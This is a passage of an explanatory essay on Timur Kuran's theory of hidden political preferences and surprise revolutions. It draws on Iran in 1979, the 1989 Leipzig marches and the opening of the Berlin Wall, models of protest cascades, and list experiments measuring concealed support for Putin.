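| 1970 | 0 | 50 percent | 80 percent | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| 1980 | 0 | 20 percent | 100 percent | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

An ambassador who served in this country for all twenty years would have accurately reported unanimous public support in every dispatch. Meanwhile, the country went from being incapable of revolution to being one modest shock away from it. In 1980 people still preferred loyalty to dissent, but by a smaller margin, and they had no reason to tell anyone.

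A revolutionary potential of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of revolution, because the score doesn't include how often something happens that makes people expect 20 percent of the country to rebel. Different situations can also get the same score. A country that would move from 0 to 40 percent opposition after a 10-point jump in expected opposition would score 0.3, like the 1970 country, although Kuran counts a shift as a revolution only if it exceeds 50 points. Calculating the score for a real country requires knowing g and x(Se), which depend on what people are hiding, so revolutionary potential explains the surprise better than it helps forecasters avoid it.

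Kuran finds signs that Iranians hid their opposition to the Shah. When the Shah formed the Rastakhiz (Resurgence) Party four years before the revolution, most politically important Iranians rushed to join, and many later turned out to have resented it. Some senior officials disliked the lavish celebrations for 2,500 years of Persian monarchy but complained only to family and close friends. These accounts mostly date from after the revolution, and Kuran warns that people who served a fallen regime have a strong motive to say they were pretending. The clerics are better evidence, because their conduct was visible at the time. Several who became prominent under Khomeini, including Ayatollah Beheshti, had been restrained in their criticism until the eve of the revolution, and some had worked for organisations linked to the Shah's government.

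### Why misery is not enough

In the model, growing discontent can bring a revolution closer without increasing public opposition. In one case Kuran works through, the 1980 country's economy collapses, and a fifth of its people come to want everything the opposition wants. The tipping point falls from 20 to 15 percent and revolutionary potential rises to 0.85, but public opposition stays at zero.

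If the angriest fifth of the country all protested on the same morning, they would pass the tipping point. But each of them expects to be alone, and the penalties for protesting alone outweigh the relief of speaking honestly. In this model, a change in private views can prepare a revolution but cannot start one. As the Russian revolutionary journal *Narodnaya Volya* put it, "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry."

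The historical evidence is roughly consistent with this. Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. The global economic shocks of the 1970s severely hurt particular groups in Iran, but also in Turkey, Brazil and India, which had no revolution. Mounk similarly argued that explanations based on deep social causes predict far more revolutions than happen. His example was North Korea, where he is sure there is a great deal of discontent.

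Discontent still matters. In the 1960 country, no rumour or broadcast could start a revolution, however many people believed it, because too few would want to join.

### Why relaxing repression is risky

A government that eases repression makes dissent less dangerous, which lowers the cut-off. It may also let people hear one another's complaints, which raises the opposition they expect. In the 1980 country, a large enough fall in the cut-off removes the loyal equilibrium. Collapse then needs no trigger, because the people who most dislike the government will oppose it even if they expect to be alone, and the rest follow.

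The 1960 country would react very differently. In Kuran's calculation, even a dramatic fall in the cut-off brings only 5 percent of people there into open opposition, and the movement stops. Ministers might well conclude that the reform had gone smoothly. Yet the country's revolutionary potential has risen from 0 to 0.75, and a rise in expected opposition from 5 to 25 percent would now be enough to start a revolution. Visible dissent is a poor guide to the danger here, which is greater than it was in the 1970 country, where nobody protested.

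Tocqueville made a similar observation about France, where the revolution drew much of its strength from districts near Paris whose peasants had long been freer and richer than those elsewhere. He thought "the most perilous moment for a bad government" comes when it tries to reform. In Iran, the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, apparently to forestall pressure from US President Jimmy Carter over human rights. He then wavered over using force against the crowds, and Kuran thinks people took this as a sign of weakness.

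These examples can mislead, because governments often ease repression when they already sense trouble, and the trouble might have grown anyway. Iran is the more convincing case, since the pressure to ease repression came partly from Washington. But many other things also happened there over those two years.

People may also keep conforming after the danger has passed. Zulfiqar (2026), in *Addicted to Conforming*, questions the assumption that they weigh the risks of honesty afresh each time. In his model, each act of pretence makes the next one easier, so the habit can persist until a shock breaks it and the pretence ends abruptly. He argues that this fits both Eastern Europe in 1989 and the survival of authoritarian values in Egypt after the uprising of 2011. Fitting past cases is a weak test of a theory, but the idea suits the greengrocer, who may hardly remember deciding to put up his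 first sign. The model also implies that a government could relax its controls, see no reaction for a long time and wrongly conclude that people had been sincere.

### Leaders who are guessing too

Ordinary people can't easily find out how much hidden opposition there is. They know their own views and perhaps those of relatives and close friends. A private poll would be expensive and dangerous, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

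Kuran compares a revolutionary leader to an entrepreneur who believes that a new product will sell but has to learn the demand for it by selling. The leader senses that discontent is widespread without knowing how it is distributed, and finds out by acting. Each part of the model gives such a leader something to work on:

- **Expected opposition (Se).** Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations partly to convince Iranians that almost everyone was against the Shah. Growing demonstrations had the same effect in Leipzig in 1989.
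- **Private preferences (g).** Khomeini persuaded very different groups that they would be better off under an Islamic government. The poor expected him to redistribute wealth, and Marxists expected a democrat who would leave them free to prepare their own revolution.
- **The cut-off (x(Se)).** A movement can offer its followers company and protection, and it can frighten everybody else. As the Iranian opposition grew, government workers joined strikes partly because they feared retribution if it won.

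In 1974 Iraq's president proposed to Khomeini, then living in Iraq, that they bring down the Shah together. Khomeini refused, quoting the Prophet Muhammad: "There is a right time for everything." But his private doubts in 1978 show that he did not know the right time had come even when the crowds were already in the streets, so his refusal showed less foresight than it seems to in retrospect.

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, thought that a leader would always emerge when one was needed. Kuran disagrees, partly because a gifted politician may join the government and save it. He also doesn't think leaders can manufacture revolutions. Generations of talented revolutionaries could have failed in the 1960 country, and historians would probably have forgotten them.

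### Why a new regime fears its own supporters

In the model, a revolution can end with the whole country publicly supporting it, including people whose private preferences are close to 0. These people liked the old government and changed sides because everyone else did. The new rulers cannot tell them apart from sincere supporters, and have just seen how quickly universal public support can vanish. Kuran thinks this is a major reason revolutionary governments turn on people who helped them win.

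Iran's revolution united clerics, secular intellectuals, communists, rich industrialists and factory workers. Many marchers had done well under the Shah and had much to lose under clerical rule. The new government executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had risked their lives in the demonstrations. It closed the universities for two years while professors rewrote their courses, and made criticism of Islam a crime. It also put Ayatollah Shariatmadari, a senior cleric who objected to parts of Khomeini's programme, under house arrest.

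Kuran gives the same explanation for the guillotining of Danton and Robespierre in France and for Stalin's murder of almost all of Lenin's closest comrades, but it is less convincing there. France was at war with much of Europe during the Terror, and Stalin's great purge came nearly twenty years after the Tsar's fall, when his fear of rivals probably mattered more than any memory of 1917. In Iran, by contrast, the leftist Mojahedin began organising strikes and demonstrations almost as soon as the Islamic government took power, hoping to set off an uprising against it.

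Preference falsification continues after a revolution, but in the opposite direction. Exaggerating one's early opposition becomes prudent, so people claim to have lost faith in the old government earlier than they did. Kuran notes a milder version after elections, when more people claim to have voted for the winner than did. Historians who collect these recollections will find what looks like years of widespread anger, and they may wonder how anyone could have missed it.

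### Hidden views in democracies

Kuran has since applied the idea well beyond dictatorships. In February 2011, as protests spread from Tunisia across the Arab world, he argued in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from stating their political views. In a 2024 conversation with Mounk, he added Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's 2016 election to his list of surprises. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also includes Barack Obama's election in *Preference Falsification* (2025).

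The model fits elections less well, because a voter can drop the pretence in the polling booth without waiting for anyone else. Hidden views might explain why experts misjudged a result, but no cascade is needed to produce it. The model applies more directly where people have to speak under their own names. Mounk's example was the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which leading American publications at first treated as a crank theory. After *New York* magazine published a long article on the evidence, several others quickly ran similar pieces, and within weeks the theory was respectable. Kuran suggested that journalists may pick up such shifts at dinner parties. Someone who notices friends privately changing their minds has a chance to start a cascade and build a reputation instead of being dismissed as a crank.

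In a polarised democracy, people may fear their own side more than the government. *Another Road to Serfdom* (Kuran, 2018) describes two hostile camps in the United States, one organised around group identities and the other around suspicion of immigration, globalisation and cultural change. Members of each camp hide their doubts from their allies. A campaigner for gun rights may privately favour a ban on assault rifles, and a supporter of affirmative action may privately think that it mostly helps people who are already privileged. Each camp therefore looks more uniform, rigid and hateful than it is. The other camp reacts to that appearance by becoming more hostile, which gives people more reason to keep quiet.

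Kuran thought in 2017 that the two camps were in rough balance. He warned that shocks such as a recession, job-replacing technologies or the loss of institutional safeguards could upset the balance, so that members of the losing camp would begin to hide their views and the winner would seem to speak for everyone. Mounk told him in 2024, a few months before Trump won a second term, that this had clearly not happened. Kuran gave Turkey as an example of a country where it had. Decades of state control over religion had built up hidden resentment there, which helped bring Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to power at the start of this century. Erdoğan's government then became repressive too, and religious observance has since fallen sharply. Kuran expects Turkish politics to swing back and calls it just a matter of time, but he gave no date.

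### Forecasts that change what they predict

By 1989 German pollsters were developing ways to detect hidden views, and Kuran hoped it might soon be possible to track revolutionary potential. Critics dispute whether surveys can do this, and some doubt that most people have a settled private view to detect. Kuran later became less optimistic. Kuran and Romero (2019) wrote in *The Logic of Revolutions* that revolutions are typically unforeseeable because nobody can observe key influences on people's decisions to join protests.

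Even a perfect survey would face another difficulty, which Kuran raised at the end of his 1989 article: "Social predictions interact with the phenomena they predict." Suppose a trusted institute announces that a third of the people in the 1980 country secretly oppose the government. If people believe it and expect that third to act, expected opposition passes the 20 percent tipping point and the revolution begins. But the government may respond to the announcement by arresting the organisers or raising the soldiers' pay in time to prevent a revolution. The institute would then look alarmist, though its survey had been correct. In the 1960 country, the same announcement would change nothing.

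Researchers have measured this effect for a much simpler forecast, the credit score, which lenders use to predict whether a borrower will repay. A low score can make borrowing harder or more expensive, which may cause the default it predicts. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, separated cause from prediction using a scoring rule that counts several lenders' checks of a person's credit record as one if they fall within 14 days. A check just after the cut-off counts separately and lowers the score by five points on average, although the underlying credit report is the same.

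Borrowers with clean records were no more likely to default after losing the points. Among those with earlier credit problems, defaults rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years, and at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and defaults was self-fulfilling. The forecast caused defaults only among borrowers who were already fragile, much as an announcement could topple the 1980 country but not the 1960 one. Unlike a credit score, which affects one borrower at a time, a political forecast could change a whole country's expectations at once.

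Duarte and Fonseca also found that scorers judged on the accuracy of their forecasts would want to limit the defaults they cause, but scorers judged on how well they separate people who default from people who don't would not. For the second group, every default that a low score causes makes their scoring look better. Anyone who publishes a ranking of governments by their risk of collapse could face the same temptation.

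## How growing protests change what people believe: East Germany in 1989

East Germans in 1989 had no trustworthy polls showing how many of them secretly opposed the government. But people in Leipzig could see how many marched on Monday evenings. Watching others act can give people accurate information, though it can also lead them all to make the same mistake.

### Following others against one's own evidence

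People often copy others because they assume the others know something. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of research on this. In one example, patients on a transplant list refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

Suppose half of all donated kidneys are good. Each patient in the queue gets a private test result that is right 70 percent of the time, and sees what earlier patients decided but not their results. The first patient's result is bad, so he refuses. The second patient can infer this from his refusal. If her result is bad too, she refuses. If it is good, the two results cancel out and she may as well toss a coin. Suppose she refuses. The third patient's result is good, but he knows that the first result was bad and that the second probably was. He puts the chance that the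 kidney is good at 43 percent, and refuses. Everyone after him will refuse too, whatever their own results.

This is an *information cascade*, in which people do best to follow others whatever their own evidence suggests. In Granovetter's riot, a large crowd protects each rioter from arrest, whereas these patients gain nothing from others joining them and copy earlier choices only for the information they reveal. In this example, one good kidney in five goes to waste, although the patients in the queue together have more than enough test results to recognise that it is good.

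Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that such cascades are fragile. The fiftieth refusal adds no information, because that patient would have refused whatever their own test showed. If the hospital then publishes one more test result, no more reliable than the others, and it is good, the next patient whose own result is good will put the odds at about 64 percent and accept, despite all the earlier refusals.

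Four decades of obedience in East Germany told an onlooker just as little, like the signs on the greengrocer's street.

### What a bystander can learn from a crowd

In 1994, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann applied this kind of reasoning to protest in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, a study of 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She uses the term "informational cascade" more loosely than the economists do. Her marchers bring hidden evidence into the open, whereas the kidney patients' choices stop revealing anything after the first two.

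In her theory, each citizen has a little evidence about how bad the government is, such as a refused travel permit or a brother in prison. Nobody can see other people's evidence. Marching takes time and may be dangerous, so people with moderate views march only if their own experience has been bad enough. Extremists march whatever their experience, so bystanders learn little from seeing them march.

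Suppose a town has 50 activists who always march and 400 moderates. If the government is tolerable, 10 percent of the moderates have a serious grievance and will march. If it is rotten, 30 percent do. A bystander who knows this expects 90 marchers in the first case and 170 in the second, so when 170 people turn up, she concludes that the government is rotten. If the town had 130 activists, she would expect 170 marchers under a tolerable government and 250 under a rotten one, so she would conclude from the same crowd of 170 that the government is tolerable.

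How much a protest changes people's beliefs therefore depends on who is in the crowd and how far turnout is above or below what people expected. A few hundred ordinary people can change many minds in a city where nobody expected any protest. If people expected a bigger march, even a huge one can disappoint them, and the movement may then collapse.

Kuran's model explains why people who already dislike a government begin to say so. In Lohmann's model, a march can also change people's private preferences. For example, a man who blamed his troubles on bad luck can start to blame the government when he sees thousands of people with similar troubles.

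By 1989 East Germany owed the West 49 billion marks in hard currency, and payments on the debt took 60 percent of its annual export earnings, according to *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall* (2014). The country's leaders had reason to hide these figures, and Erich Honecker, who headed the government, ignored warnings from his own planners. People could not learn the figures from a march, but they could learn how many others had noticed the results, such as goods missing from the shops because the state had sold them abroad.

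### Leipzig, September to November 1989

In June 1953 half a million East Germans rebelled, and the authorities crushed the revolt. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, notes that after that, mass demonstrations were unheard of until 1989. On 15 January 1989, about 500 people demonstrated in Leipzig without permission, and the police arrested 53 of them.

In May the government announced that 98.85 percent of voters had backed the official candidates in local elections. According to leipzig.travel, Leipzig's tourism site, about 10 percent had actually voted against them and another 10 percent had refused to vote. East Germans had long suspected that their elections were rigged, and this time activists could prove it because they had organised observers at the counts.

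The Monday marches grew out of prayers for peace held at St Nicholas Church since 1982. On 4 September about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for "an open country with free people", according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). Agents of the Stasi, the secret police, tore the banners down. Western cameramen filmed this, and the pictures were seen around the world. A week later the police arrested 120 people outside the church.

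On 25 September police lines blocked the way from the church to the market square. *September 25, 1989*, by the Runde Ecke museum in Leipzig's former Stasi offices, describes what followed. The crowd turned towards a larger square, met people who had been waiting in the side streets, and marched onto the ring road around the city centre for the first time. The surprised police did nothing. About 5,000 people walked part of the way round and turned back for no apparent reason. By trying to contain the crowd, the police had helped create a march the whole city could see.

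| Monday in 1989 | Marchers, according to leipzig.travel | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 | |
| 2 October | 20,000 | |
| 9 October | over 70,000 | 124,500 to 166,000 (Opp) |
| 16 October | 150,000 | 120,000 (Runde Ecke Leipzig) |
| 23 October | 300,000 | |
| 30 October | 300,000 | |
| 6 November | 400,000 | over 300,000 (Lohmann) |

The march on 9 October mattered most. Two days earlier, police in Leipzig had used dogs and water cannon against about 4,000 demonstrators. A local paper had printed a letter from a workers' militia commander who was ready to stop the protests "with weapons in hand". Employers and schools warned people to stay out of the centre, and there were rumours of tanks and an order to shoot, according to *9 October in Leipzig*. The Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing four months before, and people in Leipzig talked of a "Chinese solution".

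About 8,000 police and other security forces were waiting. Activists handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence, and the conductor Kurt Masur read an appeal for calm on the city's radio, with the support of local party secretaries. After the prayers, a crowd many times larger than the security forces moved towards the station. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, the police chief suggested a retreat. Nobody could reach Honecker by telephone, so the acting head of the Leipzig party himself revoked the order to intervene. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m.

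In Lohmann's terms, this crowd was unusually informative. Its members had good reason to fear being shot, so bystanders could infer that they felt strongly. There were also far too many of them for the party to keep blaming a few ringleaders. Marching became much safer after the police withdrew, so the 150,000 people who marched on 16 October may have revealed less than the crowd a week earlier, which was less than half the size. Protests spread across the country, the party replaced Honecker on 18 October, and the government resigned on 7 November.

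### How many people were there?

Lohmann's theory depends on turnout, and the figures for Leipzig are unreliable. In *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹* ("The production of historical 'facts'"), the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp (2012) traces the famous figure of 70,000 to members of the opposition who took calls from reporters that evening. By their account, one of them guessed 50,000, another 90,000, and they settled on a number in between. They did much the same every Monday. A contact in Berlin would tell them that there had to be more people than the week before, so they gave a higher number.

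Opp began to doubt the official crowd figure after a survey of Leipzig residents in late 1990. Of the 1,225 people surveyed, 320 (26 percent) said they had marched on 9 October, about twice the share the official figure implied. He and a colleague measured the streets and squares the crowd had filled, which came to 41,500 square metres. Photographs showed three or four people per square metre, so they estimated that between 124,500 and 166,000 people had marched.

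People might have falsely claimed to have marched, since by 1990 it was something to be proud of. So Opp's team had respondents write down whether they had marched on a form and seal it in an envelope. The number who admitted to having belonged to the ruling party also matched the party's own records, though membership had become embarrassing. These checks make his estimate much more credible than the activists' guess, although he assumes that the whole area was equally crowded.

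The inaccurate reported figure of 70,000 may matter more to the theory than the true one, because few people could see the whole march and most East Germans learned its size from the news. The reported figures rose partly because a contact in Berlin expected them to. The marches certainly grew enormously, but the numbers are too rough to show whether turnout beat expectations in any particular week. Turnout apparently did not grow between 23 and 30 October, yet the government resigned a week later.

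The later decline is easier to reconcile with the theory. The last march of the first series, on 18 December, drew about 200,000 people. By 12 March 1990 the crowd was down to about 70,000, and further series ran into 1991. Lohmann argues that the marches lost their purpose as they stopped revealing anything new. People may also have stopped marching because they had got what they wanted, since by March East Germany was about to hold its first free election.

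### Did the marches come from nowhere?

Opp has argued that the marches were spontaneous, because no organisation planned them or was strong enough to call people out. Kloss (2005) disagrees in *Revolutio ex nihilo?* ("Revolution out of nothing?"), arguing that thousands of people can gather only if they know where and when to meet. In Leipzig they knew because people had held prayers at the same church on the same day of the week for seven years. Kloss also points out that groups from across the south of the country had been meeting monthly since 1988 to coordinate their work, and that only organised observers could have proved the election fraud.

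Kloss is convincing about the preparation, but that doesn't mean the organisers could have foreseen the result. There were hundreds of small groups, and one activist estimated that at most 50 mattered politically. Such groups could set a place and time but couldn't control whether 500 people came or 100,000. On the evening of 9 October, activists who had gone back to the parish office were astonished by the crowd outside its windows.

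### The opening of the Berlin Wall

By early November the government was trying to calm the country by easing its travel rules. On the evening of 9 November Günter Schabowski, a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, announced new rules at a televised press conference. When a journalist asked when they would take effect, Schabowski looked through his papers and said that, as far as he knew, they applied immediately. Officials had meant the rules to start the next day and expected people to apply for permission first.

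Western television, which many East Germans watched, reported that the border was open. Thousands of people walked to the crossing points in Berlin to see for themselves. At Bornholmer Strasse, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control, repeatedly telephoned his superiors. They told him to let the loudest people through and to stamp their papers so they could not come back. The others saw people crossing and pushed harder. At about half past eleven, Jäger opened the barrier without an order.

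The report was false when people first heard it, but their reaction made it true. Television helped by making the news common knowledge. A rumour passed between neighbours would have brought out fewer people, and Jäger could have sent them home.

Schabowski's answer triggered the opening of the border, but the party had already lost its leader, its government and control of the streets, and it would probably have had to open the border before long. Without his answer, the border would not have opened that night, and officials might have kept some control over who crossed. Some people still wonder whether the answer was an accident. For example, leipzig.travel puts a question mark after the word "accident".

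### Who was surprised?

Most evidence of surprise comes from famous people, but for East Germany there is also a survey. Kuran asked the pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann to add a question to one that her Allensbach institute was planning. According to the notes to *Now out of Never*, it ran from 17 February to 15 March 1990, ending three days before the free election. About three quarters of the East Germans who answered reportedly said that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

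The respondents were answering from memory. People who know how an event turned out tend to think that they expected it, and this hindsight bias would make the true share of people who were surprised higher. But someone who had stayed at home in October, or had served the party until the end, might have overstated their surprise because it was comfortable to say that nobody could have known.

Surveys taken before the event avoid this problem, but the available ones cover a different question. GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, has a series of polls on whether the division of Germany would end in the foreseeable future. In 1983, only 7 percent said yes. In 1989, after reforms in the Soviet Union and Poland, 23 percent said yes, 33 percent said no and 44 percent were unsure. Most people still did not expect unification, which came in October 1990.

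Opp's findings seem to contradict the claim that almost everyone was surprised. In the late 1990 survey, which he carried out with Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, many Leipzigers said they had believed their own actions could make a political difference. Opp used this to solve the old puzzle of why people march when one person more or less in a crowd of 100,000 changes almost nothing and those who stay at home get the new government anyway. He argued that people overestimated their own influence.

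Lohmann replied that the survey could not show that people overestimated their influence. That would require knowing how much influence they really had, but the researchers treated any belief in personal influence as an overestimate. They also asked the question a year after the marches had succeeded. Lohmann doubted that people would have given the same answers if the revolution had failed, and called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling".

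She also showed that people with accurate beliefs might march. In her example, ten people live under a bad government, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Each would gain 1 from its fall and faces a private cost of revolting, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A person revolts if the cost is lower than the chance of being the one whose participation makes the difference, that is, the chance that exactly two of the other nine revolt. If c is the cost at which a person would be indifferent, then

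36 × c² × (1 − c)⁷ = c.

The left-hand side is the chance that exactly two of the other nine revolt when each does so with probability c. The equation's solutions are 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. The government's chance of falling is less than 1 percent at the middle solution and about 57 percent at the highest. The people, their costs and the government are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what people expect one another to do.

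Lohmann then assumed that everyone overestimates their influence by 10 percent. The highest solution rose only slightly, from 0.282 to 0.297, and the middle one fell from 0.036 to 0.032. Overconfidence is therefore neither necessary for a revolt nor certain to make one more likely. But this example has only ten people. In a crowd of 100,000, the chance that one person will make the difference is tiny, and Lohmann concedes that this kind of theory has trouble explaining such enormous turnouts.

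Opp replied that the 1990 surveys did show protesters overestimating their chances of changing the regime, and that the surveys revealed much more about real attitudes than a model with unrealistic assumptions. He has a point about the model, which contains no data. But Lohmann's objection to the survey still holds, because people answered after they had won, and analysis can't remove hindsight from their answers.

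Even if Opp is right, the claim that the collapse surprised people mostly holds. People can think marching will make a difference without expecting the government to fall within weeks. Many marchers wanted reform, and their state's disappearance within a year went far beyond that. By Opp's own figures, about three quarters of Leipzigers stayed home on 9 October, so many marchers could have been hopeful while most of the country expected nothing. And if the marchers did overestimate their chances, a well-informed outsider had even more reason to be surprised by the collapse.

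Opp's evidence does count against the stronger claim that surprise was universal. A simulation in *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!* ("If you go, I'll go too!") suggests how some people could come to expect change more than others. As simulated citizens exchanged information, critics of the regime came to rate the chance of change higher than more contented people did. Less mobile simulated societies as a whole underestimated that chance. If East Germany was like this, the activists were more hopeful than their neighbours partly because of the people they talked to.

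### From one country to the next

East Germans were also watching other countries. In Poland, the communists negotiated with the opposition in the spring of 1989, lost an election in June and gave up the post of prime minister in August. Moscow did not intervene. Soviet tanks had crushed the East German revolt of 1953, so this news made protest in Leipzig seem less dangerous, even though nothing had changed there.

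In May 1989 Hungary began removing the fence on its border with Austria, and on 11 September it let East Germans cross. Tens of thousands left that summer and autumn through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Neighbours could see each departure as evidence of discontent, and Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989* credits the exodus with encouraging people at home to protest openly. In early October East Germany suspended visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia. This closed the main way out, and some people who would have left may have marched instead.

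Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2018), in *Coupled catastrophes*, offer a simple model of how one country's upheaval can set off another's. Let x be the level of protest in the first country and y the level in the second, with negative numbers for quiet and positive ones for revolt. Then

rate of change of x = −x³ + x + a

rate of change of y = −y³ + y + b + σx.

Here a and b are the slowly changing pressures for revolt in the first and second countries, and σ is the strength of the first country's influence on the second. If σ is zero, the second country tips suddenly into revolt when b passes about 0.385. If σ is 0.1 and the first country is quiet but about to tip, the second can withstand pressure up to about 0.44, because its neighbour's calm helps keep it calm. Once the first country has revolted, the limit drops to about 0.27. If its pressure were 0.35, the second country would look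 stable before its neighbour's revolt and collapse soon after it, with no change in its own pressure.

Upheaval in the model can also skip a country, when the one in the middle is disturbed enough to tip its neighbour but not enough to tip over itself. Brummitt and colleagues looked for this in the Arab uprisings that began in December 2010, using shared borders and Facebook links between countries. Protests usually spread to places nearby, but some seemed to jump. Something similar happened in 1989, which they did not study. Czechoslovakia lies between Hungary and East Germany, but its government fell after East Germany's had resigned. Refugees rather than ideas may explain this jump, since East Germans travelled through Czechoslovakia to reach Hungary.

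The collapses also became faster. The historian Timothy Garton Ash joked in Prague that change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia. He was nearly right. We would expect this if people learned from each collapse how weak such governments were, but a shared cause could produce much the same sequence. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had withdrawn support from all of these governments at the same time, and the most open ones might have fallen first. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, everyone has a favourite explanation of 1989. Poles like to credit the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians credit the Hungarian reformers who opened the border.

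Hungary is the best evidence that one country's actions affected another, because the steps from cause to effect are clear. The case for a purely psychological effect is weaker. If people had learned only that communist rulers no longer dared to shoot, Romanians should have stayed quiet after security forces fired on protesters in the city of Timișoara in mid-December. Instead the protests spread to the capital, and within a week Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, fled by helicopter.

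## Whether hidden preferences can be measured

If hidden opinions help explain why collapses are surprising, uncovering them beforehand should make the surprises rarer. Noelle-Neumann asked East Germans about their revolution after it had happened. Avoiding a surprise requires asking earlier, while people still have reasons to lie. Social scientists have been trying to uncover hidden opinions since the 1980s, mostly with a method that keeps each person's answer secret even from the interviewer.

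### How a list experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people think their president should resign. In a *list experiment*, she randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy football". The second reads the same four plus "The president should resign". Each person says how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

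If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the first group has agreed 2,100 times and the second 2,700 times. Random assignment makes the groups about equally fond of football, so the extra 600 agreements must come from the statement about the president, which means 60 percent of the 1,000 people in the second group agreed with it. If only 35 percent agree when she asks them directly, she estimates that 25 percent are hiding their view.

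The protection fails for someone who agrees with all five statements, so researchers choose lists that few people would accept or reject completely. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that a longer list doesn't change how they count.

Secrecy makes the estimate much less precise, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add random variation. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) calculates that with 2,000 respondents and evenly divided opinion, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. The true figure behind the researcher's 60 percent could therefore easily be 52 or 68. She would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

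Still, list experiments can find things that direct questions miss. After Kenya's 2007 election, about as many people openly admitted receiving money from a party or politician as the list experiment implied. But the list estimate was clearly higher than the number who admitted that the money had decided their vote. Apparently people found it more shameful to have sold their vote than to have taken the money.

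### Is Putin as popular as the polls say?

In January 2015, four political scientists used the method to check Vladimir Putin's approval ratings. With the Levada Center, a respected Russian pollster, they surveyed a representative sample of about 1,600 people. Half the respondents saw the names of three party leaders and said how many they supported, which came to 1.11 on average. The other half saw the same names plus Putin's and supported 1.92 on average. The difference implies that 81 percent supported Putin, compared with 86 percent who said so when asked directly. That gap was within the margin of error, so his popularity seemed mostly real.

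Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the experiment from late 2020 to mid-2022, as the state became more repressive. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) reports gaps of 9 to 23 points in 2020–21, which looked like evidence that frightened people were lying. But the researchers had also run the experiment on figures about whom Russians had little reason to lie, including the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro and Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982.

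| Person | Date | Support when asked directly | Support in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 81% |
| Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% (two lists) |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

When researchers used lists, measured support for Castro and Brezhnev fell about as much as it did for Putin. This is probably because people undercount when a list gets longer, whoever is on it. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation. They admit that without these comparisons they might have made "very strong – and potentially very wrong" claims about how many Russians were lying.

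Supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had good reason to hide their views, because security services had poisoned him in August 2020 and the police had arrested him in January 2021. Yet in March 2021 he had 22 percent support when people answered directly and 23 percent in the list experiment. If people undercounted him as they undercounted Castro, his real support was well above 22 percent.

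Reading the gaps as fear means believing that Russians hid their opinions of Castro about as much as their opinions of Putin, and that it was safe to admit supporting Navalny just after his arrest. The other reading requires only that Castro and Brezhnev be uncontroversial. Frye and colleagues prefer it and think Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some concealment. They also mention a third possibility, that the error differs from one politician to the next, in which case these lists can't establish anyone's popularity.

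The same difficulty affects the best-known result about the war in Ukraine. For *Solid support or secret dissent?*, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) surveyed 3,000 Russians online. RFE/RL reported that in their first results, 68 percent supported the war when asked directly but only 53 percent did in the list experiment. This 15-point gap is about the same size as Castro's in 2022. But Castro's figures came from face-to-face interviews, and in another online experiment the list made Putin look more popular, so the error could go either way.

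### How much people misreport

Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments from 92 papers, all carried out by the end of 2017, with direct questions on the same topics. Average misreporting was usually below 10 percentage points, less than most researchers had assumed. People underreported selling their votes by about 8 points. The two methods showed no reliable difference on racial and religious prejudice, which surprised the researchers.

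Questions about authoritarian governments were an exception. On average, people overstated their support by 14 points in 21 studies and understated their opposition by about 8 points in 13 others. Results varied widely, and *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article, estimates that the middle half of likely results for a new study would show support overstated by 4.5 to 23.9 points. If a poll in a dictatorship reports 80 percent support, there is roughly an even chance that the true figure is between 56 and 76 percent.

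Undercounting may have distorted these averages too. If people undercount long lists regardless of what is on them, the experiment exaggerates how much they overstate support and hides some of how much they understate opposition. That would fit the overall results, in which people overstated support by an average of 12 points and understated opposition by about 4. Of the 166 experiments that Blair and colleagues could check, 160 passed a standard test for design faults. But Frye's team had also found little wrong with its lists apart from what the comparison with Castro revealed.

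Many of the experiments were too small. In 98 of the 264, asking people directly would probably have given a more accurate estimate, even though some would have lied.

### China

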